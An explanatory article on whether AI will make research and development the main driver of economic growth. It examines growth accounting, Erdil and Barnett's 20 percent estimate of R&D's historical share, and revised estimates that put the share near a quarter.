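# Will AI make research and development the main source of economic growth?

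## What does it mean for growth to come from research and development?

Living standards rise over the long run mainly because labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises. Economists have long tried to divide this growth among causes such as more and better equipment, a more skilled workforce, new technology and better-run firms. Research and development (R&D) is one of those causes. It is budgeted, organised work to create new knowledge or products, such as that done in a drug company's laboratories or a university physics department. It excludes learning on the job, improvements in management and the copying of methods already used elsewhere, although these also raise productivity.

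Because of artificial intelligence, people now disagree about how much R&D contributes to economic growth. Some expect AI to matter most by making discoveries many times faster than humans do. Others expect it to matter most through broad automation, meaning that it does ordinary paid work across the economy, from bookkeeping to retail. Both would raise output per hour. Comparing them requires a way to attribute growth to its causes, and the standard way is an accounting identity.

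### The growth identity

Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, splits growth in labour productivity into three parts that add up to the whole:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital deepening + contribution of workforce skills + growth in total factor productivity

Capital deepening is growth in capital, such as machines, buildings and software, per hour of work. Workforce skills, which Sytsma calls labour quality, improve when workers gain education, training or experience. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left over after economists account for growth in capital and labour.

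The first two contributions depend on each input's output elasticity, which is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent rise in that input while the other inputs stay fixed. If capital has an elasticity of 0.4, 1 percent more capital with the same workers and methods raises output by 0.4 percent. An input's contribution to growth is its elasticity times its growth rate.

In a hypothetical economy, output per hour grows by 2.0 percent in a year. Capital per hour grows by 2.5 percent and has an elasticity of 0.4, so capital deepening contributes 1.0 percentage point. Workforce skills improve by 0.5 percent and labour has an elasticity of 0.6, so skills contribute 0.3 points. Together these account for 1.3 of the 2.0 points, and the remaining 0.7 is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

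Economists calculate the 0.7 figure for TFP growth by subtraction rather than observing it directly, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. For example, if statisticians missed some software purchases and capital per hour really grew by 3.0 percent, capital deepening would contribute 1.2 points and the estimate of TFP growth would fall to 0.5, even though the economy hadn't changed.

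Sytsma finds that capital deepening's contribution to US growth rose from roughly 0.3 percentage points a year in 2010–2019 to 0.9 since 2023, and labour quality's from about 0.2 to 0.4, while TFP growth improved only modestly. The comparison is descriptive and cannot show that AI caused any of these changes, but it does illustrate that a technology can affect several terms of the growth-accounting identity at once. Data centres and chips count as capital. An AI assistant that brings novice staff closer to experienced colleagues may show up as better labour quality. Faster invention would, in time, raise TFP.

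The growth accounting identity has no separate term for R&D. Most of what economists credit to R&D is counted in total factor productivity (TFP), along with better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods. Measuring R&D's contribution therefore requires a separate estimate of how much TFP growth comes from research.

### How research effort becomes growth

The identity sorts growth after the fact. To predict what would happen if research effort multiplied, economists use an ideas production function, which relates the pace of technological progress to the amount of research and to the level that technology has already reached. A simple version is

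g = c × S / A^β

Here A is the level of technology (in practice, usually TFP), g is its yearly growth rate, S is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each advance to need more effort than the last. If β were zero, constant research effort would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of technology doubles the effort needed for the next 1 percent of progress, and if β is 3, it multiplies that effort by eight. Some versions also put an exponent below 1 on S because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work.

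For g to stay constant, research effort S has to grow β times as fast as technology A. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes the steady growth of rich countries in roughly these terms, with a growing number of researchers offsetting the fact that ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, research effort must grow by 3 percent for technology to grow by 1 percent, so the long-run elasticity of technology with respect to research effort is about a third.

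That invented β is close to a published estimate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, studied how much research effort progress has required. Its parameters imply an elasticity of output with respect to R&D spending of about 0.3, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The same article puts the elasticity for labour at about 0.6 in the United States. The 0.3 estimate assumes that research drives all TFP growth, which the article calls unsupported and accepts only for the sake of argument.

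In the formula, S can include research done by AI as well as by people. If AI multiplied research effort by ten overnight, and effort then went back to growing at its old rate, technological progress would be ten times as fast at first, then slow to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. With β at 3, the level of technology would end up about 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) what it would otherwise have been. A permanent speed-up would require research effort to keep growing faster than it did before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* uses the finding of Bloom and colleagues as an objection to forecasts of ever-accelerating growth, because diminishing returns may apply to research whether humans or AIs do it.

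### Who expects what

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett published the Epoch AI article that framed the current dispute in March 2025. They named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI as influential proponents of the view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating R&D. Critics replied that the three chief executives had never tried to divide AI's benefits between research and everything else. The executives' original statements mostly support the critics, with some differences among the three.

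In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could give the world 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. This is a strong claim about research, but he chose the essay's five subjects for their potential to directly improve the quality of human life, and he notes that the full list of applications includes robotics, manufacturing and energy. Erdil and Barnett describe one of the five as "economics R&D", but that chapter is about economic development and poverty, and deals largely with distributing medicines, better policy decisions and poor countries catching up.

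Amodei gives figures for growth once, in a "dream scenario" where the developing world grows 20 percent a year, with 10 points coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and 10 from the natural spread of technologies that AI has accelerated. At most half of that growth could come from research, and that half also depends on the technologies spreading. In a footnote, he says that AI will probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will become the limit. Erdil and Barnett are right that he never clearly argues for rapid growth from deployment across the whole economy. But he expects AI eventually to become so effective and cheap that the present economic arrangement stops making sense, which is hard to picture without broad automation.

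Hassabis comes closer to the view that Erdil and Barnett attribute to him. He told CBS News, in *What's next in artificial intelligence* (2025), that the end of disease could be within reach in a decade. Asked what he meant by "radical abundance", he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that if AI helped solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy would cost almost nothing, and cheap desalination and rocket fuel would follow. This abundance would start with discoveries, but someone would have to build the desalination plants, and a growth accountant would count them as capital. Hassabis himself said that the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades.

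Hassabis has also widened his emphasis. At Stanford in 2026, he said that he had science and medicine in mind as the use for AI when he founded DeepMind, and that the range of uses is now much broader and includes productivity (McDowell, 2026). He still talks about discovery first, and Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him on a coming "new golden era of discovery". He does not say in any of these remarks what share of growth comes from research.

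Altman's position is the most mixed. His *Three Observations* (February 2025) compares AI to the transistor, a discovery that "seeps into almost every corner of the economy", and imagines a million AI co-workers in every field of knowledge work. Both images describe broad automation. But Altman then writes that science will likely move much faster and that "this impact of AGI may surpass everything else" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can handle complex problems at human level in many fields). Epoch AI's paraphrase says the effect on science is *likely* to surpass everything else, but Altman used "likely" for faster science and only "may" for the comparison. He was bolder four months later, in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025): "Scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress."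 This is the closest of all these statements to a claim about shares of growth, although "overall progress" is less precise than output per hour.

The three executives do emphasize research, so the difference in outlook that Erdil and Barnett describe is real. But Erdil and Barnett cannot fairly claim that any of the three gave a mistaken account of where measured growth will come from.

Erdil and Barnett see no reason to expect most of AI's economic value to come from R&D at any point, even after AI can do all the work of researchers. They start from an estimate that R&D has driven only about 20 percent of American labour productivity growth since 1988, and conclude that AI will add more by doing the work on which the economy already spends the most. In their view, the resulting larger economy could then reinvest its output and improve through channels such as learning on the job, and growth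 might reach ten times today's rate or more. They accept that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they dispute that R&D would be the best use of it.

Sytsma is less committed and suggests that AI's largest long-run effect could be on total factor productivity (TFP), partly by making R&D more productive. Sytsma adds that such gains usually arrive late and after heavy investment in other things.

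### Two arguments for a reversal

If R&D has produced less than half of past growth, people who expect it to become the main source need to explain why AI will change that, and they have offered two reasons.

The argument from AI research is that AI systems can do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems can then do it better on existing computing hardware. If this software feedback loop outpaces diminishing returns, the supply of artificial researchers could grow far faster than any human research workforce has, and technology across the economy would advance with it.

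The argument from timing is that AI would automate research first, because research relies heavily on reasoning, mathematics and programming, which AI systems master sooner than the physical and social skills in most other jobs. For some years, research effort would multiply while the rest of the economy still depended on human workers.

Both arguments depend on research effort growing enormously, and neither requires research to have a high elasticity. The rule for contributions shows why, using invented numbers. If research has an elasticity of 0.3 and research effort grows by 50 percent a year, its long-run contribution is 15 percentage points. If labour has an elasticity of 0.6 and AI expands the effective workforce by 5 percent a year, ordinary work contributes 3 points. If both inputs grew at the same rate, ordinary work would contribute twice as much as research. The two sides therefore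 most need to settle how large the gap between the two growth rates would be and how long it could last. Erdil and Barnett reject both arguments because they doubt that AI research can go far without more computing power for experiments, and they think most research jobs demand skills that AI will acquire late.

### Growth, value and strategy

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One question is what will produce most of the growth that statisticians measure. The identity is designed for that question, but it has the same limits as gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output. As Sytsma notes, GDP largely overlooks what consumers gain from free services such as search engines and chatbots. The problem is bigger for health. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would add drug sales and the work of healthier people to GDP, and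 would reduce spending on care, but GDP would not include the extra years of lucid life. Amodei could be right that AI will do the most good in biology even if biology barely changes the growth rate.

Where most of the value lies is thus a broader question, and the answer depends on who receives the value. The Epoch AI article conflates value to companies with value to the whole economy. Much of the benefit of R&D is a spillover, meaning that it goes to people other than whoever paid for the research. Erdil and Barnett infer that companies will have less incentive to use AI for R&D and that most AI systems will earn their revenue elsewhere. This seems plausible as a prediction about revenue, but it is weak evidence about R&D's contribution to growth, because a spillover still raises output somewhere in the economy. AI companies could earn nine-tenths of their income from office work and one-tenth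 from research, and the research could still account for much more than a tenth of growth.

Strategic importance is also distinct from contribution to growth. A government worried about its position relative to rivals will care about chip design, cyber operations, weapons and AI itself, all of which are small next to retail or health care. Automated research in those fields could shift the balance of power between countries while adding little to national output, and if it came early, it could determine who controls the broad automation that follows. Someone might therefore accept everything Erdil and Barnett say about growth and still consider automated AI research the most important development to follow. Likewise, showing that AI research is strategically decisive would not show that it will account for most of the growth in output per hour.

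## How much past growth has been credited to research and development?

Erdil and Barnett claim that R&D has driven about 20 percent of American labour productivity growth since 1988. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and TFP growth supplied about 0.8 points of that. They use a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that private companies' research added about 0.2 points a year. For publicly funded research, they cite Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), which they say attributes a quarter of TFP growth to it, or another 0.2 points. Private and public research together come to 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and 21 percent of labour productivity growth.

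The totals are fairly secure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour productivity in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2022. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, workforce skills 0.3 and total factor productivity (TFP) 0.8. The bureau's *Productivity, output, and inputs* table, which runs to 2024, shows the same averages for labour productivity and TFP.

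The two research figures are less reliable. The figure for private research depends mostly on an assumed rate of return, which statisticians multiply by the growth of research spending. The figure for public research is a statistical estimate of how productivity changed after Congress changed research budgets.

### How statisticians arrive at the private figure

A drug company that develops a new treatment earns money by selling it. A competitor can then study the approved drug and build a better one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) uses this example to separate the direct return on research, which goes to the company that paid for it, from the spillover, which goes to other firms. The 0.2 points consist entirely of spillovers. Statisticians already count the company's researchers and laboratories among the economy's inputs, and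 they assume that those inputs cost roughly as much as the technology is worth to the company. TFP therefore includes only the benefit to other firms.

The formula for a year's contribution is

contribution = r × (increase in the research stock) / (previous year's output)

The research stock is the sum of past research spending, adjusted for inflation and reduced each year as old knowledge loses value. New spending enters the stock after a lag. The rate of return, r, is the yearly output that one more dollar in the stock adds, beyond what its owner earns. For private research, the Bureau sets r at 30 percent.

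The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy*, which covers 1987 to 2016, shows how this works. Between 2015 and 2016 the private research stock grew from $2,343 billion to $2,398 billion in 2009 prices. Thirty percent of that $55 billion increase is about $16 billion of extra output, so the table credits private research with 0.09 percent growth for the year.

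This calculation assumes a 30 percent return on research, r, and does not directly observe research raising productivity. The contribution is proportional to r, so a return of 15 percent would cut the 0.2 points to 0.1, and a return of 60 percent would raise it to 0.4. The Bureau of Labor Statistics based the 30 percent on a large group of studies of industries and firms, along with several that measured the returns on individual corporate research projects. But it applies that one figure to every year and every kind of private research.

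In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table, private spillovers added 0.3 points a year in 1990–2000 and in 2000–2007, but only 0.1 in 2007–2019. Because the method holds the return fixed, the contribution fell only because the research stock grew by a smaller amount relative to output. The method can't detect whether research became less fruitful.

The statisticians considered using a constant elasticity of productivity with respect to the research stock instead. They rejected this because the stock usually grows much faster than output, so the implied return on each dollar would fall sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls such a fall artificial, but it is roughly what one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded. If they are right, assuming a constant 30 percent return may give research too much credit in recent years.

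The method seems to have changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, updated in March 2025 with data to 2023, still refers readers to a 1989 bulletin for the method. The series still covers only spillovers from research that private firms finance. The 30 percent return comes from the older documents of 2012 and 2018.

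The accounts include the direct return under capital. Statisticians treat a company's accumulated research as an asset, like a machine, and give it a rental price, roughly what the company would pay to hire it for a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases this price on the rate of return for all assets in the company's industry, adjusted for taxes and for how quickly that asset loses value. Research capital contributes to labour productivity when the amount of it per hour worked rises.

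The contribution of research and development averaged 0.1 percentage points a year from 1987 to 2022, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics table. The index in the bureau's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, which works out to a more precise figure of about 0.11 points a year. The bureau puts the contribution higher in recent years, at 0.3 points in both 2023 and 2024. It was 0.6 points in 2020, but that figure is probably distorted because working hours collapsed in the pandemic and capital per hour jumped.

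Erdil and Barnett leave out research capital. They correctly describe a figure that covers only spillovers as the contribution of private R&D to TFP, but then divide it by labour productivity growth, which also includes the direct return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises users who want the total effect of research to count both its value to its owners and the spillovers. Doing so raises the private contribution from 0.2 points to about 0.3.

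### Does spending confirm the private figure?

Erdil and Barnett estimate that capital deepening accounts for about 50 percent of labour productivity growth and private R&D for about 10 percent, a ratio of five to one. They check the R&D figure against US spending, which has the same ratio, with around $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private R&D.

The reasoning is that investors shift money towards whichever of the two investments earns more, until the last dollar spent on each earns the same. If returns also diminish equally steeply in both, each one's total contribution will be proportional to the amount spent on it. Epoch AI states this condition and adds a second, that other sources of TFP growth, such as better management, must be hard to invest in directly.

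The match is flawed because companies invest for the returns they expect to receive themselves. The 10 percent is the 0.2 points of spillovers, which by definition go to other firms. Spending should instead be compared with direct returns, which are about 0.1 points for research and development and about 0.8 for all other capital. By that measure, other capital contributes seven or eight times as much.

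The spending ratio is uncertain too. The national accounts now treat R&D as investment, so if the $5 trillion follows their definition, it already includes research, and the ratio of other investment to research is four to one. Some of the spending also only replaces assets that have worn out or become obsolete, whereas growth accounts measure the contribution of increases in the stock of assets. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, research loses its value to the company that funded it faster than it stops benefiting others, so a company may need a large research budget just to maintain the value of its research stock. The check is imprecise enough that it could have come out close to five to one by luck, though this doesn't show that the 0.2-point figure is wrong.

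The check would also be poor at detecting the error that most worries critics of the estimate. If research has very large spillovers, companies will spend too little on it from society's point of view, so low spending could mean that research contributes little to growth or a lot. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this, and add that researchers duplicating one another's work could also hold spending down. They still argue that TFP varies between places and periods for so many other reasons that research is unlikely to explain most of it. That may be right, but the spending ratio is not evidence for it.

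### What happened after Congress changed research budgets

The effect of public research on productivity is hard to measure by comparing research spending and productivity over time. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is booming or when a promising technology has already appeared, and productivity might then have risen anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to isolate changes in research budgets that were made for other reasons.

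The economists collected the research appropriations that Congress made from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies that typically account for about 90 percent of federal research spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used appropriations because the money is spent years later, when companies may already have anticipated it. They looked for large changes in an agency's budget, meaning a rise of at least 5 percent or a cut of at least 2.5 percent in a year, after inflation.

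Fieldhouse and Mertens read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to work out why each of these 257 changes had happened. They set aside 46 that politicians had made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus package. The changes they kept were made for other reasons, such as the launch of Sputnik, Nixon's "war on cancer" or a new administration's views on defence.

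The study then estimated how total factor productivity (TFP) in the business sector moved over the 15 years after each budget change, compared with what its own past, the existing research stock, the share prices of innovative industries and several other indicators would have predicted. Increases in non-defence research funding had little effect on TFP for several years. TFP then rose gradually, and the effect became clearly distinguishable from zero between 8 and 15 years after the change. A budget increase that raised the government's research capital by 1 percent eventually raised TFP by about 0.2 percent.

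Part of this rise was indirect, because state and local governments built more schools, roads and power systems after federal research budgets went up, and such infrastructure also raises productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed its effect using estimates from earlier studies. This left an elasticity of about 0.11 for government research capital when the increase comes from outside defence. With that elasticity, the contribution to TFP growth was 0.48 of 1.98 percentage points a year in 1947–1969 and 0.25 of 0.98 in 1970–1989. It was 0.19 points a year in both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021, when TFP grew by 1.15 and 0.87 percent a year.

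Over the whole postwar period, this comes to about one-fifth of TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett used one-quarter, which was already out of date when they published in March 2025. The November 2024 version of the paper by Fieldhouse and Mertens gives one-fifth, as does the December 2025 version. The correction makes little difference, since one-fifth of 0.8 is 0.16 points instead of 0.2. For the years that Erdil and Barnett were interested in, the direct estimate of 0.19 is almost exactly what they assumed. They applied too high a share to a lower rate of TFP growth than Fieldhouse and Mertens use, and the two differences nearly cancel.

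Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that the estimate relies on one country and about 70 years, which is not many observations for effects that take a decade to appear. He also raises the possibility that budgets respond to technological opportunity. American politicians learned from Sputnik that they were behind, but also that space research was likely to work. If Congress tends to fund fields that are about to produce results, the estimate will overstate the general effect of research funding. The estimate controls for share prices, which should capture some of this because investors would also notice a promising field, but probably not all of it.

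The results are more sensitive to some choices than to others. Including the 46 budget changes with economic motives hardly alters them, so the judgments about politicians' motives matter little. Leaving out NASA, whose budget swings were among the largest, gives the same elasticity with a much wider margin of error. When Fieldhouse and Mertens drop the years around the space race, the results are only marginally statistically significant. The elasticity also depends on how quickly research capital loses value. It ranges from 0.09 if the capital loses value twice as fast as official statisticians assume to 0.18 if it never loses value.

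Clancy finds some reassurance in a study by Arnaud Dyèvre, which uses a very different method. Using about 7,000 observations, Dyèvre compared firms by how closely their patents matched the research that government agencies were funding. A 1 percent increase in relevant government research funding raised a firm's productivity by about 0.024 percent after five years. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.2 percent, because Dyèvre measured yearly funding rather than the accumulated stock, but it supports the view that the effect is real.

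The biggest gap is defence research, which has made up about half of the government's research capital since the Second World War. Fieldhouse and Mertens assign it no contribution at all. Their estimates of its elasticity run from −0.13 to 0.20, with margins of error too wide for any of them to be informative. The internet began as a defence project, though classified work may spread slowly or never. A method that looks 15 years ahead could miss benefits that took longer, so the true contribution of public research could be well above 0.19 points.

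Statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics credited public research with much less, 0.05 percentage points a year for the total economy from 1987 to 2016, against 0.14 for private research. They assumed a return of 10 percent on public research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140 to 210 percent for research outside defence. The two returns refer to different stocks, since the Bureau's includes defence and loses value more slowly, but Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate of public research's contribution is still almost four times the Bureau's.

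The 10 percent return on public research was a cautious guess. In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had essentially one relevant study, of 16 rich countries, and its results implied a return of about 30 percent, the same as for private research. The Bureau's economists chose a lower figure because they were reluctant to rely on a single study and knew that much public research has no commercial purpose. At 30 percent, the public contribution would have been about 0.15 points, close to what Fieldhouse and Mertens later found. The newer evidence is better than what the Bureau had, so 0.16 to 0.19 seems a more reasonable range than 0.05, though the question isn't settled.

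### Growth in other countries

All of these figures concern growth inside the United States, but other countries use American discoveries too. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, applied the same list of budget changes to 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. An increase in US research appropriations equal to 1 percent of the federal research stock raised TFP abroad by about 1 percent at its peak, 12 years later. (The 0.2 percent for the United States refers to a 1 percent rise in the stock itself, so the two effects aren't on the same scale.)

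The gains were largest in poorer countries. TFP rose by about 1.8 percent at the peak in countries that never joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, compared with 0.7 percent in the OECD's original members. De Souza and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes through imported machinery, medicines and software, or from skipping a generation of technology, as when countries adopted mobile phones without building landlines. That could explain why the countries with many scientists of their own did not benefit most, even though they might be better able to absorb new knowledge.

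The paper compares gains at home and abroad by weighting each group's rise in TFP by the size of its economies and adding up 15 years of gains, discounting later ones by 7 percent a year. The United States captured between 45 and 57 percent of the total, depending on the year used for the weights. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the American share because it leaves out gains in countries beyond the 69 studied. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it has the same weaknesses as the original list of budget changes it relies on. TFP is also harder to measure abroad. For example, countries with older accounting rules still count companies' own research towards TFP instead of capital. However, the larger effect in poorer countries also appears among those with modern rules.

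The foreign gains from American research are about as large in dollars as the domestic ones, but they are spread over much more output, so the result doesn't imply that research's share of world growth is twice its share of American growth. It does show that we can't simply apply the American percentage to the world. The 20 percent estimate also leaves out what American firms gain from research done abroad.

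### The share recalculated

With these corrections, the original calculation can be done in several ways. All the shares in the table are calculated from the published figures, which are in percentage points a year, with 1.9 as the growth rate of labour productivity.

| Version | Private spillovers | Public research | Private research capital | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 0.20 | 0.20 | omitted | 0.40 | 21% |
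| Public research at one-fifth of TFP growth | 0.20 | 0.16 | omitted | 0.36 | 19% |
| The same, with research capital | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 25% |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens' figure for 1990–2021, with research capital | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for public research, with research capital | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 19% |

The best single estimate is that a quarter of past growth can be credited to research and development. Most of the difference from Erdil and Barnett's 20 percent comes from research capital. The revision by Fieldhouse and Mertens matters less than rounding. The 0.20 for private spillovers was published as 0.2, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which alone could put the 25 percent in the third row anywhere between 22 and 27 percent.

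The sum also combines two estimates that were not designed to be added. The private estimate covers private nonfarm business from the late 1980s, while the public estimate uses an elasticity estimated on data for the whole business sector from 1948 to 2021. Fieldhouse and Mertens also use a version of TFP adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, while the Bureau's version has no such adjustment.

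Crediting both public and private research also risks some double counting because, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions, public science often leads to private technology. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that each additional dollar of non-defence government research capital generates up to 20 cents of private research capital, so the overlap in spending is modest. Their estimate is less informative about how much of the value of private research depends on earlier public science.

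The assumed 30 percent return remains the weakest part of the calculation. If the true figure were 60 percent, private spillovers would be 0.4 points, and the total in the fourth row would rise to 0.70, or 37 percent of labour productivity growth. Even if all TFP growth came from research, adding research capital would bring the total to only 0.91 points, or 48 percent. Economists using this identity therefore can't credit research with most of past growth, whatever return they assume, unless the other influences on TFP were lowering it. To get above half, they would have to argue that research also caused some of the investment in ordinary machines, buildings and software that the identity credits to capital.

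## Do growth accounts understate what research contributes?

Research probably did cause some of that investment. When engineers develop a better machine tool, manufacturers that already owned all the equipment they wanted have a reason to buy more. The growth identity counts these purchases as capital deepening, although nobody would have made them without the invention.

### Investment that follows invention

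Suppose that TFP rises by 1 percent and that the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.4. Output first rises by 1 percent. Existing machines and buildings now earn more, so investors add 1 percent to them, which raises output by another 0.4 percent. Investors then add a further 0.4 percent to capital, which raises output by 0.16 percent. The rounds keep shrinking, and together they raise output by about 1.67 percent. Growth accounts record two-fifths of that increase as capital deepening.

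The same result follows from the identity. In a steady state, meaning a long period of constant growth rates, capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour. Leaving workforce skills aside, the identity then becomes

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth in output per hour

and moving the last term to the left-hand side gives

growth in output per hour = TFP growth / 0.6

The 0.6 is labour's elasticity, which economists usually estimate from labour's share of national income. The growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes the same feedback from capital to output and back to capital.

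The United States has come fairly close to this steady state. A more skilled workforce, like higher TFP, makes it more worthwhile to invest in capital, so the formula should include both. Skills contributed 0.3 percentage points and TFP 0.8, for a total of 1.1. Dividing that by 0.6 gives growth of 1.8 percent a year, compared with actual growth in output per hour of 1.9 or 2.0 percent, depending on the source.

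Applying the rule to research raises Erdil and Barnett's estimate from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or 35 percent of the 1.9 points of growth. The 0.5-point estimate, which includes companies' own research capital, rises to 44 percent of growth, but this is slightly too high because the 0.4 elasticity of capital already covers research capital. If research caused all TFP growth, its contribution would be 1.33 points, or 70 percent.

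The objection changes the answer only if research causes most TFP growth. To account for half of the growth in output per hour, research would have to contribute 0.57 of the 0.8 percentage points of TFP growth, or about 71 percent. It could do so if the return on private research were 60 percent instead of the assumed 30, because private spillovers and public research would then contribute 0.59 points together.

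There are two reasons to be cautious about the higher figures. First, investment doesn't follow invention automatically, because someone has to save the money. Two countries with access to the same inventions can end up with very different amounts of machinery. Second, the multiplier applies to anything else that raises output, including better management and copied methods. New capital would follow if AI greatly expanded either research or the ordinary workforce, so anyone comparing the two who applies the multiplier to research has to apply it to ordinary work as well.

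The rule is also a poor guide to any particular year. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that US labour productivity had made solid gains in recent years while TFP had grown little since a surge after the pandemic. Capital can grow faster than TFP when companies invest in the hope of later gains. It seems too early to credit research with growth that depends on whether data centres pay off, even if one could say that research caused the investment in them. Advances in AI research are a large part of the reason companies are building them.

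### Does all TFP growth come from ideas?

One influential family of growth models, called semi-endogenous, would support the 70 percent figure because it attributes all long-run growth to ideas. The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out an early version in 1995. Research drives growth within the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside it.

Unlike a hammer, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and more people searching for ideas can make everyone richer. Steady growth requires ever more searchers, but the share of workers in research can't rise forever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Jones (2023) concludes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number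 of people worldwide searching for ideas.

Growth in recent history has temporarily exceeded its long-run rate because both education and the share of workers in research have been rising. In an earlier paper, Jones attributed 30 percent of US growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education, 50 percent to the rising intensity of research worldwide and 10 to 15 percent to world population growth. The last two raise growth by producing more ideas, so ideas account for 60 to 65 percent. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, similarly attribute more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to education and research intensity together.

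These estimates of ideas' contribution are about three times Erdil and Barnett's 20 percent. Part of the difference is legitimate, because Jones includes research done in other countries and measures capital relative to output, so that investment caused by better technology counts towards technology. Most of the rest comes from assuming that all TFP growth is growth in the stock of ideas.

A footnote in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* shows how the assumption works. After subtracting the contributions of education and capital, Fernald and Jones have growth of 1.61 percent a year left to explain. They divide this by the growth in the number of researchers, 4.2 percent a year, and get 0.38, the elasticity of technology with respect to research effort. Multiplying that elasticity by the growth in researchers returns 1.61 percent, so the calculation attributes all of the remaining growth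 to research. If the remaining growth had been 3 percent, the elasticity would have been 0.71, and the calculation would still have attributed all of it to research. This is a reasonable way to set up a forecasting model, but it can't show whether research caused the growth.

The models also define research more broadly than the data do. They include anyone who looks for a better way of doing something, such as a mechanic who improves a repair or a shopkeeper who tries a new layout. Economists measure research by counting people employed as researchers, or by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. If informal searching produces half of all new ideas and grows at the same rate as formal research, the model could predict growth perfectly while attributing twice as much of it to formal R&D as formal R&D produces.

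In a later accounting exercise that allows for more causes, Jones attributes about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the other 80 percent or more to education, research intensity and declining misallocation. Misallocation means that workers or capital are used where they produce less than they could elsewhere, so reducing it raises TFP without any new invention.

Bloom and colleagues, whose work on diminishing returns supplied the 0.3 elasticity mentioned earlier, also use TFP growth to measure research output. According to Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, they assume that

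TFP growth = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of researchers rose dramatically after World War II, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) stayed fairly constant. Bloom and colleagues infer that research productivity fell, which is what they mean by ideas getting harder to find. They also studied individual technologies and industries, where research output is easier to identify, but their result for the whole economy depends on TFP growth being a good measure of new ideas.

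Growiec and colleagues doubt that total factor productivity (TFP) measures only ideas. They cite an estimate by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from customers shifting towards firms with high mark-ups (prices well above costs). They also note that TFP has stagnated for decades in Canada and Italy and sometimes falls. If TFP measured only ideas, a fall would mean that a country had lost some of its technology.

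If half of TFP growth comes from reallocation between firms, at most 0.4 of the 0.8 points can come from research. Erdil and Barnett estimate the same figure by other means, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the periods differ and some firms may have gained customers through successful research.

Growiec and colleagues also measure research output by patent applications, using data from 1968 to 2019. Applications grew by 3.2 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by 2.1 percent, so applications per researcher rose. But when they measure new applications relative to the stock of existing patents, output per researcher fell by about 1.3 percent a year. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends on whether one counts the number of new ideas or the percentage they add to the existing stock.

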